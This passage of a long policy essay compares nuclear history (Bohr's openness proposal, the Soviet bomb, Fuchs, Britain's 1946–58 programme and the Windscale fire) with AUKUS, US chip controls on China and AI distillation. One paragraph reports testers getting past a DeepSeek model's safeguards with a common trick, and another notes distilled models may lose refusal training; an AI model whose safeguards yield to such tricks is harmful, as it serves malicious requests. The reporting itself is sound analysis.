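Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's idea that same month at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In a short aide-mémoire (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*), they turned down the suggestion that the world be told about the bomb so that countries could agree on how to control it. They wrote that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration", and agreed to continue their collaboration after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it.

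That promise was rather fragile. After Roosevelt died, the American officials in charge had no authenticated copy of the aide-mémoire, and the State Department notes that War Secretary Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

The last point of the aide-mémoire called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he was leaking nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bush wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet. Another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, was already spying for Moscow and had arrived at Los Alamos the month before.

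### What Moscow knew and when it acted

Much of what historians know about the Soviet side comes from Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and papers that became available as the Soviet Union opened up. Holloway found that the MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month Bush briefed Roosevelt. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, according to a 1995 review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

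The Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that was years away could not help to stop it. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on "work which had no future", according to a KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995).

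Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to the American project. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret programme. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start one too.

| Date | What Moscow learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | The MAUD report's finding that a bomb is feasible | Nothing |
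| 1942 | Flerov's inference, and reports of German work | Stalin orders a study of whether a uranium bomb is possible |
| Late 1944 to mid-1945 | Fuchs's information on plutonium and implosion | Beria takes charge; the project grows slowly |
| August 1945 | The bomb works, and the Americans have used it | Stalin orders a crash programme |
| Early 1950 | Truman announces a hydrogen bomb programme | Stalin signs decrees for a Soviet one within the month |

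The Soviet wartime programme was small. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, complained to Beria that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the colossal effort abroad (letter reprinted in Cold War International History Project, *Soviet Nuclear History*, 1994). Holloway estimates that the programme had perhaps a thousand people in early 1945, and maybe fewer. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more staff for Kurchatov's laboratory.

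On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made building the bomb his top priority. The following January he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union began this effort just after a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people and devastated its western regions.

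Stalin was afraid that Washington would use the threat of the bomb to dictate the post-war settlement, a tactic known as atomic diplomacy. He does not seem to have feared an American attack, since the United States was demobilizing and he expected the next great war in perhaps twenty years. In his chapter *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway writes that Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, intended partly to deprive it of gains in the Far East. In Holloway's view, Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender, but he also believed the bomb would help him deal with Stalin.

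### Was openness available?

Bohr's proposal would have mattered only if Moscow and Washington could have reached an agreement. They tried in 1946, after the United States had used the bomb. In March a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

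Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan much tougher before he presented it in June. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block the punishment of violators. He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet Union would therefore have revealed secret information before the United States gave up anything of similar value, and the United States could still have withdrawn.

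The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that was just as one-sided. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. The plan kept the veto and left each country to set the penalties for violations in its own laws.

Each government was asking the other to take the first big risk. At the end of December the UN commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals. The vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

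Stalin's cables from that autumn show that he took the negotiations seriously, at least as diplomacy. In November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international inspection. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway doubts that this meant either man thought an agreement was possible or desirable. It made sense for them to offer a reasonable-looking alternative while the crash programme went ahead. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

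The Americans weren't much more sincere. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946 and kept negotiating only for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

American overconfidence was probably one of those causes, because a government that expects to be ahead for a generation has little reason to trade its lead away. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in secret. They needed less than four. Groves knew that the Combined Development Trust held 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not cope with the industrial work.

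The failure of the Baruch Plan is good evidence that openness was not possible in 1946, but weaker evidence about 1944, when Bohr made his proposal. By the time Baruch spoke, the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and Stalin had started his crash programme. Holloway also points out that Moscow and Washington held no talks on the substance of the problem between Hiroshima and June 1946. In 1944 both sides had less to give up, because the Americans had no bombs and the Soviets had only a small research project. But agreement would have required Stalin, Churchill and Roosevelt to trust one another with something none of them fully understood, and Churchill and Roosevelt were unwilling even to raise the subject with Stalin.

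### Exclusion, Hiroshima or Stalin

Moscow learned in 1941 and 1942 that its allies were building a bomb without it, but the Soviet programme stayed small for three more years. This is the best evidence against blaming exclusion for the race, since the programme should otherwise have grown quickly once Moscow found out. However, Moscow was fighting a war and didn't fully trust its spies, so it might have reacted sooner in peacetime or with better information.

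The timing fits Hiroshima much better than exclusion. The hydrogen bomb followed a similar pattern. Soviet physicists recommended building one in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until Truman announced the American programme early the next year. Beria was busy with the first Soviet atomic test in late August, but that doesn't explain his inaction over the next five months. In his letter to Stalin, he argued that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because the enemy was going to have it.

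However, exclusion and Hiroshima are hard to separate completely. In a passage that Carnegie Quarterly quotes, Holloway argues that the American monopoly on the bomb worried Stalin more than the bomb itself. That monopoly existed only because Washington had kept the technology from Moscow. Still, milder forms of openness, such as Bush and Conant's suggestion to share the science but not the manufacturing details, would have left the United States as the only country with bombs.

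Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs. His judgement is more persuasive because he shared Bohr's view when he started his book and gave it up while working on it, but it is still a judgement about something that never happened. He also thinks Truman should have spoken plainly to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, where Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. A franker statement might have made later relations somewhat less hostile. But Stalin might well have heard it as a threat, and it might even have speeded up the Soviet programme by convincing Beria that his spies were telling the truth.

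Even if Stalin would have built a bomb regardless, the United States and the Soviet Union could still have raced, and there is strong evidence that each made the other build faster. Stalin's crash programme was a response to American bombs. The Soviet test of August 1949 then prompted the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union followed. An open policy in the late 1940s could probably have changed, at most, how fast the Soviet Union built its bomb and how hostile the two countries became. It would not have kept the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power.

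The most reasonable reading is that Stalin's ambitions made a Soviet bomb likely, Hiroshima made it urgent, and exclusion mattered mainly because it left the United States as the only country with the bomb. This doesn't fully support critics of technology blocs, because Moscow tolerated its exclusion for years without racing to build a bomb. It also makes a rival's inactivity seem less reassuring. Someone examining the Soviet programme in early 1945 would have found perhaps a thousand people doing mostly laboratory work, and might easily have concluded that Moscow wasn't very interested.

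Zaidi and Dafoe warn against taking the comparison with AI too far. The world saw what a nuclear weapon does to a city before governments tried to control such weapons, but there may be no similar demonstration of a future technology. An excluded rival might then never have a single moment of alarm like Stalin's, or might have one over something much less conclusive.

### Fuchs and the leak through Britain

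Fuchs is the usual example of how a secret can leak through an ally. He was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. After the war began, the British interned him and sent him to Canada, then brought him back to work on the bomb in Peierls's research group in Birmingham. When Britain merged its programme with the American one, he and Peierls went to the United States with the British team. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion in the Theoretical Division.

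Soviet scientists had no plutonium of their own to study, so they didn't know how often its atoms split spontaneously. Fuchs told them the rate was very high. This meant that a gun-type plutonium bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another, would go off too early and fizzle. A plutonium bomb needed implosion, and in June 1945 Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the American implosion bomb. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, were under pressure to work quickly, so they based the first Soviet bomb on it.

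Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. Flerov thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean all the spies together saved roughly two or three years.

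In *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves. The spies also helped less with producing the nuclear material, which takes most of the labour in making a bomb. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium did not start until June 1948. If the designers could have worked out implosion on their own by the time they had enough plutonium, Fuchs's description of the bomb saved less time than its detail suggests. Some lucky finds may have been as valuable as the stolen information. In 1945, Soviet scientists found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

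The alliance was also only partly to blame for the leak. Keeping the British out would have stopped Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans at Los Alamos who were also spying for Moscow. The MAUD report leaked from inside Britain before the two countries had agreed to build a bomb together, so the joint project didn't cause that leak. Still, Fuchs was probably the most useful of the spies, and he reached Los Alamos because the Americans relied on Britain's judgement of its own people. Both governments later had reason to tighten their vetting.

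The partnership also slowed the Soviet programme. Britain and the United States had bought up so much uranium that in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough for a bomb. Gordin concludes that this hampered them significantly. The shortage eased after 1946, when they found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and prospectors later found plenty elsewhere. Nobody seems to have estimated the delay in months, so we cannot say whether the partnership on balance sped up or delayed the Soviet bomb.

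Fuchs's information also affected diplomacy, because it showed Moscow how few bombs the United States had. There were nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. Stalin could therefore take a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe with less fear of the consequences. The Americans lost some of the bargaining power they expected from their monopoly two or three years before it ended.

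## Do excluded rivals speed up today? China, AUKUS and chip controls

Stalin knew for years that his allies were building an atomic bomb without him, but he made a Soviet bomb his priority only after Hiroshima. Today the main excluded rival is China, and the United States and its allies exclude it openly. Britain and the United States are helping Australia get nuclear-powered submarines, largely with China in mind. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan also restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

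Saying that a rival speeds up can mean that it tries harder, gets the technology sooner, or takes less care, and these don't always happen together. A country that can no longer buy foreign chips may spend heavily on making its own and still get the technology later, because it has less computing power than if it had kept buying them. Tegmark's warning that both sides will cut corners is about care, so bigger budgets and more submarines can't confirm it.

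### China's objections to AUKUS

China has opposed AUKUS most visibly at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't use their nuclear material to make them. In June 2023 the Chinese envoy, Li Song, objected that the deal would give one such country, Australia, tons of weapons-grade uranium (China Daily, 2023). His objection reflects a real difficulty, because inspectors cannot reach a submarine's fuel while it is at sea (Canberra Times).

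In November 2021, two months after the AUKUS announcement, the agency's Board of Governors agreed by consensus to discuss the submarines as a separate agenda item. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called this "a very unusual and extraordinary move". Park's *China Opposes AUKUS Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* reports that China also asked for a special committee and wanted the three countries to suspend their submarine work until the committee reached a consensus. A seat on that committee would have let China hold up the project indefinitely.

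None of this has stopped AUKUS. In 2022 China circulated a seven-page paper accusing the three governments of taking the agency "hostage", but the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he was satisfied with their openness so far. The UK government (2025) complained of "repeated attempts by one member state" to put AUKUS on the agenda. It was on the agenda again in June 2026, when Britain replied to "false narratives" on behalf of all three partners (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS*, 2026). The EU told the same meeting that it did not want a standing item on AUKUS (European External Action Service, *EU Statement on Agenda item 7*, 2026).

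Beijing has protested against AUKUS for nearly five years, which is decent evidence that it dislikes the pact but poor evidence of an arms race, because protesting takes little effort and China would have reason to do it even if it felt no threat. What China has built is a better test of whether AUKUS is feeding an arms race.

### Submarines and warheads before and after 2021

China does not publish the size of its submarine fleet, so the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, used satellite images of the shipyard to estimate China's submarine output. The journalist Brad Lendon and The EurAsian Times (2026) report the results.

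| Chinese nuclear-powered submarines | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number launched | 3 | 10 |
| Total displacement | 23,000 tons | 79,000 tons |

The United States launched seven submarines in the later period, displacing 55,500 tons in total. China's output more than tripled, and the change came almost exactly when AUKUS was announced.

However, the causes of the increase predate AUKUS. Bohai Shipbuilding, the state-owned company that builds China's nuclear submarines, expanded its yard at Huludao between 2019 and 2022 and added a second construction hall (Breaking Defense, 2026). The work began about two years before the AUKUS announcement in September 2021. A nuclear submarine also takes several years to build, so China had probably ordered many of the ten by then.

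A later change fits the timing of AUKUS better. In March 2026 the head of US naval intelligence, Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, testified that China was moving from diesel-electric submarines to "all-nuclear construction", according to SlashGear's *US Navy Claims China's Submarine Fleet Could Soon Go All-Nuclear*. China has more than 60 submarines, about 14 of them nuclear-powered. Brookes expects it to have about 80 by 2035, half of them nuclear. That would add roughly 26 nuclear boats in nine years, or nearly three a year, compared with the two a year China launched from 2021 to 2025.

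AUKUS might have contributed to that decision, but China had plenty of other reasons for it. *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026) lists the jobs China wants its undersea forces to do, including protecting its own missile submarines, cutting sea lanes and striking valuable targets. China would want to do all of these in a war with the United States whether or not Australia had eight nuclear submarines. The American navy already has about fifty nuclear-powered attack submarines, so it is probably the main force Chinese planners have in mind.

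Nuclear warheads are a weaker test, since the Australian submarines will carry only conventional weapons. Still, if AUKUS had badly frightened China, China might have built warheads faster, and production seems to have slowed instead. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s through 2024, an average increase of about 100 a year. Its December 2025 report found that production had slowed, though China remained on track for 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Reaching 1,000 would take only about 70 or 80 more a year.

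The Pentagon's forecast of at least 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 has not changed in four years of AUKUS. Its November 2021 report, which relied mostly on information from before AUKUS, already gave that figure. By July 2021, outside researchers had also spotted more than 200 new missile silos under construction in the deserts of western China.

These figures aren't very reliable. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a bad record on this subject, and quotes an American general who told Congress that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". The Pentagon's December 2025 report is also less detailed than its predecessors. It doesn't mention China's ballistic missile submarines. Korda (2026) attributes this omission to a new format that leaves out older assessments.

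On this evidence, China's build-up mostly continued a trend that began before AUKUS. We can't yet rule out a response, because Australia isn't due to get its first nuclear-powered submarine until the early 2030s, and China may already be planning for that date. AUKUS could also have sustained a build-up that would otherwise have slowed, and we couldn't detect that by counting submarines.

### Other countries that want nuclear submarines

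AUKUS may do more to cause an arms race by encouraging other countries to seek nuclear-powered submarines than by adding eight Australian boats. Before 2021, the United States had shared naval reactor technology only with Britain, which had nuclear weapons. South Korea had wanted nuclear-powered submarines for years, and Moon Jae-in supported the idea in his successful 2017 presidential campaign. After AUKUS, Washington could no longer tell Seoul that it never gave such help to countries without nuclear weapons.

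In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. A joint fact sheet the following month confirmed that the United States had agreed to this and would work with South Korea on ways to get the fuel. When President Lee Jae-myung asked Trump for that fuel, he argued that diesel submarines were not good enough at tracking North Korean and Chinese ones, rather than pointing to Australia's example. Seoul asked because of its neighbours' submarines, though AUKUS probably made it easier for Washington to agree.

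North Korea is a poor example of imitation, because Kim Jong Un announced that his country was designing a nuclear-powered submarine in January 2021, eight months before AUKUS. In December 2025 state media showed him inspecting the hull of one that they said would displace 8,700 tons. State media also warned of a "nuclear domino" after Washington approved South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines, but North Korea's own project was already under way by then.

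As far as is publicly known, Japan has only talked about nuclear-powered submarines. The October 2025 coalition agreement between its governing parties called for submarines with "next-generation" propulsion, and the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, would not rule out nuclear power. Asia Times suggests that China's own shift to nuclear submarines could spur other countries in the region to build them. If it does, Chinese planners will face more nuclear submarines belonging to American allies, and they probably won't care much whether those allies were copying Australia or reacting to China.

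### What the chip controls have done to China

The American controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking tools as well as chips. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the most important machines, introduced their own export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after talks with Washington. China had been unable to buy the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML since 2019.

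The allies agree on the general aim more than on the details. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. That same week it was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act, a bill that could block ASML from selling some of its machines to China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The bill would make allies tighten their controls or face American restrictions on their equipment. It covers the sale and servicing of older machines that China can still buy. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, reports for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the Dutch trade minister is working with France, Germany and the European Commission to stop the bill.

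The controls seem to have left China with much less computing power than it would like. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out what was probably inside. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 working Huawei chips, with the combined performance of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

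The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2. One site can't represent a whole country, but the gap in total production is also large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They attribute much of this gap to export controls, which limit both the quality and the number of chips Huawei can make.

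AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Epoch AI, the research group that published both of these studies, expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. But over the same period it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold.

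China is also clearly trying harder. Its main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, but the fund's increase was larger after them. Huawei has brought forward its plans for new chips. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters that it trained on its own chips without any from Nvidia.

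The controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to help one another. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade in which DeepSeek gets computing power that it can't buy elsewhere, and Huawei gets a leading AI developer to improve the software for its chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that by December 2026 Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek published the software it uses to run the model on these chips, which makes it easier for other companies to run their models on Huawei's chips.

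Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, though. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, but TechNode (2026) reported that the company had no plans to train models on them. The installation schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei has already put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

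Chip controls will probably give China an independent chip industry sooner, because its companies have more reason to struggle with Huawei's hardware when they can't buy whatever they want from Nvidia. But the controls also leave China with less computing power for AI now, and probably for some years. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States had sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would have provided more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

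Chinese state media draw the opposite conclusion. The headline of *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (Chen, 2026) quotes the view that restrictions "only lead to stronger China". That could prove right in the long run, if Huawei catches up and Western companies have permanently lost the Chinese market, but it isn't right yet for computing power. Someone who expects powerful AI in two years should therefore think more highly of the controls than someone who expects it in fifteen.

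### The dispute over distillation

China's best AI models are less far behind than its computing power would suggest. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. American officials think distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains much of why the gap isn't wider.

A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to companies short of computing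 power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it repeatedly.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and made no specific promises. In September, the United States publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to train competing ones. Hsiao (2026) found in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

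A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Nobody has published an estimate that would settle this. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American account justifies stricter controls and the Chinese one credits Chinese engineers.

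If the American official is right, exclusion has been incomplete. China gets models sooner than its own chips would allow because its developers can learn from the American models they are trying to match. This resembles the diffusion in Gan's model, where a follower that copies most of its progress slows down when the leader does. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But if most of China's progress is its own, an American pause would give it more opportunity to catch up.

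Washington is still closing gaps in its chip controls. On 16 November 2026 it restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in other countries, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

### Does an excluded rival take less care?

There is much less evidence about care than about effort or speed. For submarines, the most suggestive evidence is the "pier side sinking" of a Chinese submarine, which the Pentagon's 2025 report mentions, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). American officials had said in 2024 that it was a new nuclear-powered type and that it sank at a yard near Wuhan. That yard was known for diesel-electric submarines, so the accident could be a result of expanding too quickly. But China has not explained it, and one accident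 can't establish a trend. In 2003, long before AUKUS, a much worse accident killed all 70 people aboard a Chinese diesel submarine.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese AI models have had weaker safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported in September 2025 that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those models are now out of date, and the testers worked for a competing government. More importantly, the comparison doesn't show that exclusion caused the difference, since DeepSeek might have neglected safeguards just as much with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips.

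Chip controls could plausibly affect safety in several ways. Safety testing uses computing power, so a company short of it may cut the tests before anything that customers notice. A company that distils another's model may copy its skills without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also lists the recent boom in open models as something that changes in chip supply can affect. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw it if someone finds a dangerous flaw.

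The controls could also make China's AI safer, because developers with fewer chips can train fewer very powerful models. To learn which effect is larger, researchers would need safety records for the same Chinese developers from before and after October 2022, ideally including how much computing power they used for testing. Most of these companies had no comparable models before that date, so even complete records would only partly answer the question.

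## What Britain did when it was cut off, 1946 to 1958

British records from the 1940s and 1950s are a better test than Chinese ones of whether exclusion makes a country careless. Between losing American nuclear cooperation in 1946 and regaining it in 1958, Britain built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and the plutonium reactor that caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, in October 1957. Isolation probably contributed to the fire, and supporters of sharing can cite it as a consequence of shutting out a capable ally. But many decisions that British officials made for themselves also contributed.

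### How Congress came to cut Britain off

Congress spent much of 1946 arguing about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States. Senator Brien McMahon's bill gave control to a civilian commission and, according to Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, originally left room for some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Then in February the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies, Alan Nunn May, was a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project. Congress renamed the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and made it much stricter. Under the final Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, anyone who passed on "restricted data" could face the death penalty. The term covered civilian as well as military information, and the Act made no exception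 for wartime allies.

Congress learned only in 1947 of the secret Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt had made with Britain (International Churchill Society, 2013). The administration had reasons to keep it secret. A US State Department paper records that when Britain proposed new terms for cooperation in April 1946, American officials objected that these would change the agreement, so they would have to report them under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires members to register their treaties.

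McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that "there would have been no McMahon Act" if senators had seen the agreement, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. That may not be true. The agreement gave Britain a veto over the bomb, and under the wartime arrangements Britain was also receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo while American plants were short of it. Both facts were poorly received when the administration disclosed them in 1947. Had senators known them in 1946, they might have been more eager to pass the Act.

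### Britain builds its own

Britain was already considering a bomb of its own before Truman signed the Act in August 1946. Ministers set up a committee on the subject in August 1945, officials were planning plutonium production by September, and the engineer Christopher Hinton opened a headquarters for the production plants in February 1946. Some in London had never wanted to depend on the Americans. In 1941, when Britain was still ahead, Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell advised against asking the United States to build the enrichment plant, writing that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

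The Act took away the main alternative to a British bomb and gave the bomb's supporters a strong argument. At a secret meeting in January 1947, to which the main economic ministers were not invited, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development". The ministers present agreed to go ahead with the bomb.

British scientists could build a bomb without American help partly because Britain had taken part in the wartime project. William Penney, who led the work on the British bomb, had been at Los Alamos, and the scientists who came back from America favoured plutonium because enriching uranium would cost far more. But the Quebec Agreement had kept most of them away from the American plutonium plants, so they knew more about the bomb than about the reactors they needed to make its plutonium.

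Some exchange resumed in January 1948 under a modus vivendi, an informal arrangement that needed no Senate vote. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, explained the terms to Congress's atomic energy committee. Britain gave up its veto over the bomb and let the United States have all the Congo's uranium for two years. The British negotiators had orders not to ship any of their 3,200-ton stockpile, but they agreed to part with most of it. In return, Britain got technical information in agreed areas where sharing would also benefit American security. Lovett called the exchange "heavily loaded in our favor" and expected the Americans to learn more than they shared.

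The agreed areas included reactor design. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948), American scientists had visited England by July to discuss reactors designed to use their heat, and were pleased with how much their hosts told them. So Britain was not completely cut off while it was building the Windscale reactors. But American officials became much warier, particularly about plutonium production, once they learned that Britain was going to make weapons. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who told them, was a Soviet spy. After Britain exposed Klaus Fuchs in February 1950, the talks went into what Secretary of State Dean Acheson called a "deep freezer".

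Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952, less than six years after the decision to build one. The United States set off its first thermonuclear explosion a month later, and in July 1954 Churchill's government decided that Britain needed a hydrogen bomb. Churchill argued that only the most modern weapons would preserve Britain's influence. Brown adds that ministers wanted to restrain the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union. They also hoped that a hydrogen bomb would persuade the Americans to resume cooperation, which Macmillan later called "the great prize".

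Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that an ally's nuclear programme can strengthen a great power's commitment to it. That may have happened with Britain, but the timing suggests that Sputnik mattered more. Eisenhower promised Macmillan renewed cooperation in late October 1957, three weeks after the satellite's launch and two weeks before Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test. By then, making material for that bomb had put Windscale under great strain.

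### A reactor that stored heat

Windscale had two reactors, known as piles. Each was a large block of graphite with horizontal channels through it. Staff loaded cartridges, which were uranium rods in aluminium cans, into the front of the channels, and used cartridges fell out of the back into water. Air flowed through the channels to cool the fuel, then went up a chimney about 400 feet high.

The graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms. But fast neutrons also knock carbon atoms out of place in the crystal. A displaced atom holds extra energy, and in cool graphite it tends to stay where it is. If the graphite gets hot enough, some of the atoms slip back and release their energy as heat, which warms the graphite around them and frees more atoms. The physicist Eugene Wigner foresaw the effect while working on the Manhattan Project, so engineers call the stored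 energy Wigner energy.

The British learned how serious this was when one of their reactors heated up for no obvious reason. After that, they released the energy deliberately by reducing the airflow and running the reactor at low power until the graphite passed about 250 °C. They then shut the reactor down and let the release spread through the block. If the release went well, temperatures levelled off and then fell. Over the years, the energy became harder to release.

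Demand for weapons material made the piles more dangerous. In 1950, under pressure to meet the timetable, staff trimmed the metal fins on the cartridges so that they would absorb fewer neutrons. The hydrogen bomb then required tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which Windscale made by putting cartridges of lithium and magnesium in the pile. Both metals burn easily. Britain wanted to finish its tests before an international ban could stop them, so there was no time to build a separate reactor. To make more tritium, managers reduced the cooling fins again and put more material in each cartridge, despite warnings from technical staff. These changes created hot spots that went unmeasured, because the designers had placed the pile's thermometers for the original pattern of heat.

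### The fire

The historian Lorna Arnold persuaded the government to release its papers and used them to reconstruct the accident in *Windscale, 1957*. *Nuclear Engineering International* summarizes her account and that of Penney's official inquiry.

Operators began Windscale's eighth Wigner release on 7 October. The next day they thought the release was dying away and heated the pile again, although parts of the pile were still getting hotter. Penney concluded that this second heating came "too soon" and was too rapid. It most likely burst at least one fuel can, and the exposed uranium reacted with the air. Heat from that reaction and more Wigner energy from the graphite then started the fire. Penney couldn't rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first, and Arnold thought the exact cause was still unclear.

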